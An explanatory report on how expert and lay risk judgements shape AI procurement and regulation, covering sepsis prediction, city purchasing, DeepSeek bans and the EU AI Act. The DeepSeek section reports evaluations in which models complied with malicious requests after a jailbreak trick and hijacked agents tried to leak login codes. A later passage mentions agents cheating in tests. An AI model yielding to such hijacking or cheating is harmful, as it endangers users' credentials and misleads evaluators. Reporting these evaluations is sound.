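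Forecasters' past accuracy is of limited help in judging their estimates of catastrophic risk. In the tournament, superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 2%, and specialists put it at about 9%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. This suggests that both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, but it is little evidence of whether better AI will kill anyone. A legislator who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% or at 15% therefore isn't contradicting specialists as a group. If she is certain that the chance is zero, she is claiming knowledge that neither group had.

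### What a death count leaves out

Even perfect figures might not be the right standard. Slovic's 1979 study found that specialists rated risk almost entirely by annual deaths. In 1987 he argued that lay people's basic idea of risk is "much richer than that of the experts". Lay people consider whether those exposed agreed to the danger, whether they also get the benefits, and whether anyone can stop the process if it goes wrong, none of which a count of deaths measures.

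Choosing what to count also involves values, as Slovic later showed with coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in American coal mines fell per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner. Using accurate figures, a mine owner could say the industry had become safer and a union could say it had become more dangerous.

The contrast between narrow specialists and broad-minded lay people is weaker for AI. The researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed ranked the use of data without consent among their top three harms, although it need not injure anyone. A large majority also worried that AI's harms and benefits would be spread unequally. Specialists evidently care about consent and fairness, but a typical test score doesn't measure either.

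In *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review of Slovic's work, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepted that some of these concerns are legitimate but argued that much of what looks like a richer way of thinking comes from mental shortcuts. One is probability neglect, in which strong feelings about an outcome keep people from considering how likely it is. He cited an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee in which students said they would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

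A consistent dislike of shocks can't produce both answers. Paying $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock values the shock at about $700 ($7 ÷ 0.01), while paying $10 to avoid a 99% chance values it at about $10. When the students faced a possible $20 loss instead of a shock, the median payments were $1 and $18, much closer to what the odds imply. The students understood probability, but their dread of the shock seems to have kept them from applying it.

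Sunstein's larger worry is that policy based on such feelings protects the wrong people. Tengs and Graham estimated in 1996 that the United States could have prevented about 60,000 more deaths a year by spending the same money on different life-saving measures. Their calculation treats every death as equally bad, which Slovic disputes, but anyone who defends the existing spending has to explain what justified the additional deaths.

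Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues replied in 2006 that people's beliefs about danger follow their cultural commitments, so people who prize individual initiative, for example, tend to see less danger in guns. If officials dismiss such beliefs as errors and defer to experts, they may settle a political dispute while claiming only to correct facts. Sunstein answered that beliefs shaped by culture can still be mistaken. The two sides are closest on cases where people agree about the facts and still object, because probability neglect can't fully explain those objections.

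### Telling an error from a difference in values

The evidence supports sorting a decision maker's disagreements with technical assessments into three kinds. She has made a factual error if her judgement depends on a claim that good evidence from a comparable setting contradicts. She differs in values if she accepts the evidence but objects to a feature that the system really has, and objects to the same feature elsewhere. If the evidence is thin, or specialists given the same question disagree widely, the matter is open and nobody can justifiably call her mistaken.

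Suppose that the head of a school district turns down the weapons detector:

| Her reason | What else is known | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It wrongly flags one bag in ten | A trial in her own schools found one in 1,000 | Factual error |
| It wrongly flags one bag in ten | Only the supplier has tested it, in an office building | Open |
| Students can't refuse the scan | She also opposes compulsory bag searches by guards | Difference in values |
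| Students can't refuse the scan | She supports compulsory bag searches by guards | Consent is not her real objection |

In the last case, she may dislike machines or have an unspoken doubt about accuracy, and someone needs to ask her again.

One test for probability neglect is whether a decision maker who opposes scanning children in schools would change her mind if false alarms were 100 times rarer. If not, she may be ignoring the odds, or she may believe that schools should never scan children without consent. Someone who holds that principle would still hold it if the scanner never made a mistake.

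Specialists should answer the same questions. An engineer who calls the detector safe because it clears 99.9% of harmless bags is assuming something about what the school does after an alarm, and the district head probably knows more about that than the engineer.

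## How do these judgements affect what organisations buy?

The head of the school district can argue about the weapons detector because somebody has measured its false alarms, but many buyers have no such figure. They often decide how closely to examine a product based on its price, the supplier's reputation, what the supplier wrote on a form and perhaps the product's country of origin.

The best evidence on public buyers comes from American cities, which get most of their AI from private companies. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in information technology or innovation departments. Their roles ranged from procurement staff to chief data officers, so the group includes both decision makers and people closer to specialists. The researchers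 recruited them through personal contacts, and the sample leans towards large cities. Readers can learn from interviews like these how a purchase escapes scrutiny, but not how often it happens.

### Noticing that it is AI

A city can review an AI product only if somebody recognises it as AI. One employee said that, as far as they knew, their city had never bought anything related to AI, but colleagues said it had. The mistake is easy to make because the term covers so many kinds of system. Johnson and colleagues counted any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and the cities' examples included chatbots, gunshot detectors, licence-plate readers and school bus routing programs. Robodebt, which used rules written by people, would have counted too. A manager who thinks of AI as chatbots may not think to mention the bus routing program.

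Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025) report in *Want Accountable AI in Government?* that suppliers also increasingly add AI features to products under existing contracts, without telling the public or city staff. Several of the city employees they interviewed had struggled to switch these features off because the features were part of software their city could not do without. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

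### Price decides who looks

For a large purchase, suppliers usually submit competing proposals, a committee scores them and lawyers negotiate a contract. Below a certain price, employees can often buy what they like with a government payment card. One procurement director explained that cities set these thresholds to "triage risk", treating the most expensive projects as the riskiest.

A product's price is a reasonable guide to how much public money its purchase could waste, but a poor guide to the harm it could do to residents. For example, a city might hold a full competition for a $60,000 program that schedules snow ploughs but not review a free tool that transcribes interviews with children in care. In an actual case from one of the seven cities, an employee used a free transcription tool that lacked a proper way of asking for consent, and its supplier could have used residents' information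 to improve its models.

Software that an organisation gets for free can bypass the checks that a purchase would trigger, as happened in New Orleans. In 2018, the public learned that the city's police had been using software from the data company Palantir to decide where to send officers. Civil rights groups warned that it could be racially biased. Because Palantir had donated the software, the deal did not trigger the usual checks, such as debate and approval by the city council. Council members and other key officials did not know about the partnership, so they had no chance to question it. We can't tell from this whether the software was biased or whether the council would have rejected it.

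Cities can also "piggyback" by adopting a contract another government has negotiated, often without adding terms of their own. Johnson and colleagues conclude from interviews that most AI reaches cities by routes that avoid a full competition, but they did not count purchases, so the share is uncertain. Cities can still review AI that arrives by these routes. One of the seven cities sent even donations through its central review and required a contract for them.

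### What reviewers ask

In many cities, the only people who examined an AI product were IT staff using their usual checklist. They asked whether it was secure, easy to use, easy to set up and compatible with the city's other systems. These questions are sensible for any software, but they don't cover whether the product's predictions are correct. Reviewers of ordinary software can often assume that it does what its developers specified, but a trained model can run without bugs and still be wrong about, for example, one person in five.

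Several employees did not know what else to ask. In one purchase, nobody discussed with the supplier whether the chatbot might give residents wrong information. Those who asked for figures had trouble interpreting them. A privacy specialist said that her department asked for a model's R-squared value, the share of variation in an outcome that the model accounts for, but could not tell whether the answer was good.

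Existing rules also influenced which dangers people thought of. Employees of cities with privacy programmes asked suppliers where their training data came from and whether people had consented. Those in cities without privacy or surveillance policies spoke much more favourably about AI for policing. Two cities could therefore examine the same camera system and worry about different things.

Some cities now sort AI products into high and low risk before reviewing them, so that their few experts can concentrate on the high-risk ones. A low-risk request may be approved the next day. Some cities sort by the product's stated purpose, before anyone has chosen a supplier. Purpose is a much better basis than price, but reviewers are still judging risk without test results, and the name on the request or their familiarity with similar tools could affect their judgement.

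### What suppliers write on the form

Buyers who do ask for evidence increasingly use a standard form, the AI FactSheet. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, designed it to help its members find out what they are buying. The form has 23 open questions on subjects such as a system's purpose, training data and performance. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies.

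Two researchers scored each form from 1 to 3 on several subjects. Suppliers did best at explaining their products' uses and limits, for which 16 of the 39 forms got full marks. Twenty-two got the lowest mark on training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, although 18 of these named a measure such as accuracy without giving a number.

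The numbers that suppliers did give were hard to use. None came from a publicly available dataset, so a buyer couldn't compare two products. One supplier reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". If it had tested its chatbot on library opening hours, and a rival had scored 80% on questions about who qualifies for housing benefit, the rival might well have the better product. Another supplier answered a question about performance by saying how much time its product saved on writing reports, which matters to a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

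Agencies and suppliers wanted different things from the form. Many agency staff hoped to use it to judge whether a system was good enough and safe enough for their purposes. Suppliers knew that the coalition published completed forms in a searchable registry, where customers might first come across their products, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. However, most suppliers supported stricter evaluation, and one agency employee cared only about whether the AI solved the problem.

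Suppliers also had reasons unrelated to product quality for leaving answers blank. They feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public records laws, and many had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it had been trained on. For these reasons, and because 21 of 39 forms lacked results, a blank answer is only a weak sign that a product is unsafe.

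When agencies lacked usable answers, they often relied instead on certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO standards. These show that a company follows certain baseline practices, but not whether its model is biased or gives correct answers in a particular city. The coalition's own reviewers mainly checked that the forms were complete.

Kuehnert and colleagues, who worked with the coalition and volunteered in it, think the form is more useful as a way to start a conversation. For example, one supplier wrote that it dealt with bias through mandatory human review. A buyer could ask who reviews the cases, how many each reviewer sees in an hour and how often they overrule the AI.

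### The Epic sepsis model

Researchers can sometimes compare a supplier's figures with results at a customer's site. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software keeps the records of a large share of American patients, released a program that scored each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the program.

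Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who does not. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the program on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. The table shows the results when the hospital raised an alert at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The figures in the second row follow from the published totals.

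| Hospital stays | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| Without sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The program missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of the patients with sepsis it flagged. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of all sepsis cases.

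A buyer who asked only about the program's accuracy would have learned little. It was correct for 80% of the hospital stays, but because sepsis is uncommon, a program that never raised an alert would have been correct for 93% of them.

The two groups' results differed because they had defined sepsis differently, not because Epic had made an arithmetical error. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. It had therefore trained the program to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Wong and colleagues used a definition closer to the official one and excluded scores produced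 after a clinician had intervened.

Epic used data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and more data would not have solved the problem. A hospital executive might find that number reassuring, and might also trust a program from the company that already ran the hospital's records. This is an inference, because nobody asked the executives. They would have exposed the problem by asking what Epic had counted as sepsis, and when.

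This account is out of date, because Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites.

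False alerts remain a problem. When the researchers set each site's alerts to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The score needed to do this was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or get far too many alerts. All four sites had tuned the program first, so the results do not show how well it works without tuning. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had moved to the new version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

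A buyer can't simply assume that every supplier's figure is too high, either. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined 22 outside tests of Epic's programs:

| Epic program | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
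| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Epic's figure for its deterioration program was almost exactly right, but its figure for its end-of-life care program was far too optimistic. Some of the outside tests used unusual groups of patients, such as people with advanced cancer, which probably explains part of the gap. A hospital that judged both programs by whether it trusted Epic would have been wrong about one of them.

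### After the contract

Cities usually had to sign a contract before they could use a supplier's system, so they often discovered harmful behaviour after they had lost most of their bargaining power. Several employees regretted the terms they had agreed. One city that was struggling to reach its supplier found that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

Suppliers often provided no performance figures once a system was running. Staff in one city wanted to know whether their gunshot detector still worked, but the supplier neither shared results nor explained how to test it, so the staff devised their own measures. Other employees thought monitoring was the supplier's job. But suppliers have little incentive to look for bad results, and a city that waits to hear from them may hear nothing and assume the system is working.

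Whether a warning had any effect depended on who could act on it. In one city, council policy required an AI review and did not let suppliers withhold basic performance information as "proprietary", so the IT director rejected a product whose supplier did so. In other cities, reviewers had no power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead although the supplier had failed to meet the city's standards.

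### Judging software by its country

The Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. On January 31, Texas became the first American state to ban it from government devices, in an order that covered AI and social media apps linked to China (Government Technology). Taiwan barred its government departments from using the service in February (Rabiega, Laudani and Veyet, 2026, *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek*). By March, several bureaus of the US Commerce Department had banned it too, according to Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*.

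These bans had a technical basis. The Conference Board's *State and Federal Governments Move to Ban DeepSeek on Government Devices* explains that DeepSeek stores the data it collects on servers in China, where the government may be able to demand it. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* adds that DeepSeek's login page included code connected with China Mobile, which the United States has banned because of its links to the Chinese military. It also reports that a security firm had found weak encryption. An official who types a confidential memo into the app risks exposing it, however well the model answers.

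But DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models' weights, or trained parameters. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, distinguishes three ways to use the same model:

| How an agency uses DeepSeek | Where its data goes |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app or online service | DeepSeek's servers in China |
| Downloaded weights on the agency's computers | Nowhere else |
| Weights that another company hosts | The hosting company |

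The worry about Chinese servers applies only to the first row. One Commerce bureau told its staff not to open "any applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek", in an email quoted in Engadget's *Commerce Department divisions reportedly ban DeepSeek from government devices*. The email rules out the app, but it is less clear whether staff could use an American supplier's program that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers.

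In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Its evaluators ran DeepSeek's weights on local machines instead of testing the company's online service, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The table combines Ticong's figures with those in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

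| What the evaluators measured | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with openly malicious requests after a common trick to defeat safeguards | 94% | 8% |
| Tried to leak login codes when an attacker hijacked the agent | 37% | 4% |
| Repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, in English | 5% | 2–3% |
| Repeated them in Chinese | 12% | 2–3% |

The bans were usually imposed because of concerns about where users' data goes. None of NIST's main findings concerns this, so its evaluation, which came about six months after the Commerce bureaus acted, could neither confirm nor refute those concerns. It did find a different serious weakness. An attacker may hijack an agent that runs on DeepSeek's weights and make it send phishing emails, even if the agent runs in an American data centre and sends nothing to China. A buyer could reasonably conclude from the tests that such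 an agent should have no access to mailboxes or passwords, wherever it runs.

Decision makers conflated the two issues. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Darin LaHood, a member of Congress, hoped the evaluation would build support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The Commerce Secretary announced the results by saying "American AI dominates", which gives a sceptical buyer a reason to want a second opinion from outside the department. Still, the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss as a matter of presentation.

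Running the weights locally does not remove every concern about content. According to an article in Just Security, a locally hosted Chinese model still repeats official positions, for example by denying the Tiananmen Square massacre, though according to another article there, the downloadable DeepSeek model shows fewer signs of censorship than the hosted one. NIST also found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese developer, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. Such censorship matters little to a roads department planning snow-plough routes, but a library that tested the model only in English would miss what its Chinese-speaking visitors would see.

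Country of origin therefore tells a buyer something, but it is a crude guide. In July 2026, NIST judged that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, might resist hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested (NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026)). American developers' models can be hijacked too. NIST reported that when more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, they succeeded at least once against every model. A ban based on origin alone also has drawbacks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) warns that cutting American organisations off from Chinese open models could harm their own security, and describes a company whose investigation of a cyberattack stalled because hosted models refused to help.

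Test results also go out of date. In 2025, evaluators at NIST found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By May 2026, the new DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026).

### Remedies and the evidence for them

No study has compared organisations that adopted a remedy with similar ones that did not, so the evidence comes from interviews and product tests.

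Reviewing every AI product, whatever its price, would cover donations like the one in New Orleans that escaped review. Three of the seven cities had set up an AI review separate from their purchasing rules, and one ran it through a central system that handled all software requests. An employee there was fairly confident of catching any AI, but nobody checked how many products the review had missed. Reviewers also need the power to refuse products. The IT director who turned down the secretive supplier had that power, though this is only one example.

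Contract terms are harder to assess. The GovAI Coalition publishes clauses that require suppliers to plan for incidents, fix them and let the buyer monitor performance. Most of the cities Johnson and colleagues studied intended to pick the clauses that mattered most to them. No one has measured whether cities with these clauses suffer fewer failures. The clauses also don't cover free tools that employees sign up for by accepting the supplier's own terms.

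A pilot lets buyers see how a product works on their own cases. Staff can first run the program silently and compare its output with what happened, so that it affects no one. The main limitation of a pilot is its size. In 300 hospital stays at Michigan's rate, about 20 patients would have sepsis. If the program missed 13 of them, the hospital could conclude only that the true share of missed cases was probably between 43% and 82%. That would be enough to reject the first Epic model but not to choose between two decent ones. A hospital with good records can avoid waiting for new cases by running the program on last year's patients. A city that has to sign before it gets access needs a contract that lets it leave after the trial.

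Independent tests have the best support because they have made new information available to buyers. Outside studies exposed weaknesses in Epic's first sepsis model. The second version fixed some of the faults they identified, though the studies may not have prompted it. In DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. NIST evaluators, who chose their benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that were not public, found it closer to a model released eight months earlier. Neither example proves that testing prevents harm. Wong and colleagues, for example, did not measure whether the better sepsis model saved lives.

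Kuehnert and colleagues recommend combining disclosure forms with audits, trials and system tests, but they present this as a hypothesis. They also suggest that governments share what they have learned as customers. If cities each tested the same chatbot separately, they would all pay for much the same information. But some of the work can't be shared, as the four health systems with different alert settings found, so each buyer would still have to test the product on its own people.

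## How do these judgements affect what regulators and lawmakers attend to?

A city that misjudges a product mostly harms its own residents, but a misjudgement by a regulator or legislature can affect which dangers a whole country examines. Environmental regulation provides a well-documented precedent. In 1987, specialists at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranked environmental problems by risk and found that much of the agency's effort was going to problems other than the ones they ranked highest.

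### The EPA ranks its own problems

For the EPA report *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 of the agency's managers and experts divided its field into 31 problems, such as abandoned hazardous waste sites, indoor radon and pesticide residues on food. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other health effects, damage to ecosystems, and losses such as damaged materials and poor visibility. They did not combine the four rankings, which would have meant deciding how much damage to ecosystems is as bad as one case of cancer.

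In *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, Morgenstern (1987), who directed the agency's policy analysis, says the rankings took about nine months and a lot of guesswork. The experts had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants but little or none on hundreds, perhaps thousands, of others. They had to judge whether the agency had studied the worst 30 first or had seen only a small part of the danger. Still, they came to trust the rankings in broad terms.

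In EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), Frederick Allen, who took part, compared the results with opinion polls from 1984 to 1986. The last column below comes from Morgenstern.

| Problem | Specialists' ranking | Public's ranking, out of 15 | EPA's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | 1st | High |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | 6th | Low |
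| Indoor air pollution | High for health | 10th | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | 11th | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and material losses | 15th | Low |

The specialists concluded that the agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the estimated risks. The match was imperfect, since the public ranked accidents at chemical plants third but Morgenstern lists accidental releases of toxic substances among the problems that got little effort.

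Public opinion reached the agency mainly through Congress, which wrote its laws and set its deadlines. Nobody asked members of Congress which problems they thought most dangerous. A senator who considered waste dumps a minor hazard could have voted to clean them up because voters wanted it. The comparison is evidence that the public's fears shape official priorities, but it doesn't show whether officials share them.

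The public and the specialists were also answering different questions. In the polls Allen used, 76% of people called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to threaten their own health. People apparently knew the danger was local. The specialists were estimating total harm to the country and had deliberately left out whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or fairly shared.

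Lack of information probably explains some of the gap too. In Vermont, residents feared contaminated drinking water most and indoor air pollution and radon least. A citizens' committee then spent a year studying the state's problems and ranked indoor air pollution and radon among the highest risks and drinking water in the middle. The state's budget still stayed closer to what residents feared. The committee may have changed its mind because it learned the facts or because it adopted the outlook of the specialists who supplied them.

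### Objections to the ranking

Knowing which risk is largest isn't enough to decide where to spend the next million dollars. If indoor air pollution killed 1,000 people a year and waste dumps killed 50, for example, a million dollars might still prevent only two deaths from indoor air but ten from dumps. The EPA's specialists had not considered cost or feasibility. Morgenstern admitted this, and only suspected that the agency should shift its effort, because the first steps against a neglected risk are usually cheap. He also thought the mismatch was "not necessarily inappropriate", since some risks were low because the agency had worked hard on them, and industrial water pollution, for one, might rise again if the agency relaxed its efforts.

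Another criticism of ranking by risk was that a ranked list hides the uncertainty in the estimates. In EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991), Adam Finkel, who studied risk management, cited a published estimate that the natural toxin in a daily portion of peanut butter was 18 times as risky as the pesticide Alar in a daily portion of apple juice. After allowing for uncertainty, he was 90% sure only that the peanut butter was somewhere between 300 times more risky and 30 times less risky. He put the chance that the apple juice was riskier at one in three.

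Lawrie Mott of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, warned in the same issue that ranking would turn into triage, with all the money going to the top few problems. The philosopher Mark Sagoff objected that the size of a risk is not all that matters. Lightning killed more than 200 Americans between 1987 and 1989 and terrorists killed none in the United States, yet people reasonably worried more about terrorism, because it attacks the principles that let people live together. People may likewise be angrier about a leaking dump than about radon in the soil, because somebody's negligence caused the leak and nobody is to blame for the radon.

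EPA's outside science advisers reviewed the study and recommended in *Reducing Risk* (1990) that the agency aim for the greatest reduction in risk. They conceded that the public might sometimes be reacting rationally to something experts had left out.

The legal scholar Driesen (2001), in *Getting Our Priorities Straight*, went further and doubted that anyone had shown the priorities to be wrong. Stephen Breyer and Cass Sunstein had criticised rules that cost a great deal for each life they saved. Driesen replied that such figures measure how strict a rule is, not which problems an agency put first. An agency may leave a dangerous chemical unregulated because a court blocked its rule, even if the chemical was a high priority. Judging priorities requires looking at the order in which an agency takes up problems, which ones it drops, and how it divides its staff and money. The EPA's specialists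 partly did this by considering the agency's effort, but most research on AI has not yet done so.

### Finance, health care and federal documents

For AI, the nearest equivalent compares risk with what official documents discuss. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 proposed and enacted federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. A language model had scored each document on 14 sectors of the economy and 24 risks, with 1 meaning no mention, 2 a brief mention and 3 a clear description of governance measures. The study compared these scores with ratings from the 272 experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, who had rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5.

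| Sector | Documents that mention it | Of those, documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 61% | 68% |
| Public administration | 57% | 69% |
| Scientific services | 57% | 41% |
| Information | 45% | 45% |
| Health care and social assistance | 25% | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 14% | 39% |

The experts typically called finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, but few documents discuss it. Public administration is among the most widely discussed sectors, although the experts considered it less vulnerable than other sectors to most risks.

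To measure the gap for each risk and sector, Hung and colleagues converted the rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the sector's share of the documents on that risk:

*gap = (vulnerability rating − 1) ÷ 4 − share of documents on the risk that mention the sector*

For example, experts considered finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance. If the vulnerability rating is exactly 5, the gap is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Finance had the largest mismatch of any sector when the gaps were combined across all 24 risks. Finance and health care had the largest mismatches when the calculation also accounted for how detailed the documents were.

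These scores can rank the sectors, but they don't measure how much governance is missing. A sector rated 3 and mentioned in half the documents has a gap of zero, but there is no reason a middling rating should correspond to half of all documents. A sector rated 5 would have a gap of zero only if every document on a risk mentioned it, and it would make little sense for a law about fighter jets to mention it.

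The archive also leaves out most laws that apply to AI without being about AI. American law bans discrimination in lending whatever method the lender uses, so it covers a bank's AI credit program. Banks and hospitals already work under many such rules, which could make new AI documents less necessary. The rules may still miss some problems, such as a credit program whose decisions nobody can explain. The mapping is good evidence of where Congress and federal agencies have focused their writing on AI, but weak evidence of how well people are protected.

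Hung and colleagues also worry that lawmaking is slow. Several of the enacted documents took over a year from proposal to enactment, and one took 664 days, while OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5. But the 664-day document was a provision on research fellowships at the National Weather Service that mentioned AI as a possible topic. Another, which took 445 days, concerned AI training for government buyers. Neither shows how fast Congress acts on a danger it considers urgent. However, counting only enacted documents leaves out proposals that never became law.

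### Which risks the documents discuss

The documents also treat risks unequally. The table gives some of Hung and colleagues' counts.

| Risk | Documents that mention it (of 684) | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
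| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 | 48 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |

Robustness here means working reliably when conditions change. Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact, such as when two companies' pricing agents push each other's prices up.

The documents differ most clearly from specialists' views on power centralisation, which the Delphi panel placed among its five most severe risks. They more closely match the priorities of the security practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed, whose leading threats included security weaknesses in AI systems but not power centralisation. However, those practitioners ranked misuse by adversaries first, and only about one document in six mentions weapons or cyberattacks, though some relevant national security documents may be secret.

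A broader mapping found much the same. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) piloted a method for classifying over 950 governance documents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative has since applied it to about 1,000. Security weaknesses, governance failures, robustness, privacy and transparency got the most coverage. AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human work and culture, the centralisation of power and environmental harm got the least.

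This is not independent confirmation, because Hung and colleagues took both the 684 documents and the scores from the same project. Most of the archive is US government proposals in English, so it can't show what regulators attend to elsewhere. Proposals that never reached a vote also count as much as laws in force.

The scores come from a language model, which the researchers chose after comparing several models with human reviewers on only six documents. They found that models tend to score a risk as covered wherever a text uses the language of governance. That could inflate the figure of 267 federal documents scored as addressing governance failures. It probably doesn't explain the low figures at the bottom of the table, because this kind of error would raise them.

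Neither mapping compared the documents with public opinion, so nobody knows whether AI policy follows the public's fears as the EPA's priorities did.

### Sorting AI by use and by capability

In Europe, legislators have written their own ranking into law. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems into four levels according to what people use them for. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, give an example of each:

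| Level | Example | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring | Ban |
| High risk | Safety components in critical infrastructure | Requirements such as risk management and human oversight |
| Limited risk | Chatbots | Duties to be open with users |
| Low risk | Classifiers that do not interact with people, in non-sensitive areas | No special duties |

A system can belong to two levels at once, for example if a high-risk product also talks to customers.

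This scheme worked badly for models with no particular purpose, because the European Commission's April 2021 proposal based the levels on a system's intended use. The same model could write a poem, screen job applicants or give advice about poisons, and its developer might not know how people would use it. Member states had already begun to discuss general-purpose systems when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and its sudden popularity made the problem hard to postpone. Negotiators therefore added separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which depends on how capable a model is. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

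Each scheme covers systems that the other misses. A small program that suggests drug doses uses far too little computing power to count as a systemic risk, but its use in medicine can make it high-risk. A very capable model is subject to extra duties even if its developer has no particular use in mind.

Neither scheme starts from a measured failure rate. Schnitzer and colleagues turned the rules on use into a series of questions to help staff classify systems, and none of the questions is about how often a system fails. Two agents with very different rates of cheating in Gray Swan's tests would be put in the same level if they did the same job. Tests matter later, because high-risk systems have to meet accuracy requirements.

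The company that makes or uses a system therefore often makes the first judgement about its risk level. Schnitzer and colleagues built their questions into an online tool and tried it on 78 practitioners at a company with over 100,000 employees. They watched 11 people classify real systems, among them a program that looks for fights in video from trains, and let the other 67 use the tool alone. Most of the 11 worked in technical or product roles, and eight called themselves moderately or very familiar with the law.

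Even so, they struggled with the law's terms, starting with "AI system". "Safety component" was harder because the Act defines it differently from the EU's machinery rules, so someone who knew those rules could misclassify a system without noticing. To decide whether a product was high-risk, they also had to know whether any of 20 other EU laws required an outside body to assess it. When the tool asked about banned practices, several people considered how somebody might misuse their system instead of what it was for, and often misclassified it as a result. People whose systems had a clear purpose were more confident than those whose systems did many things.

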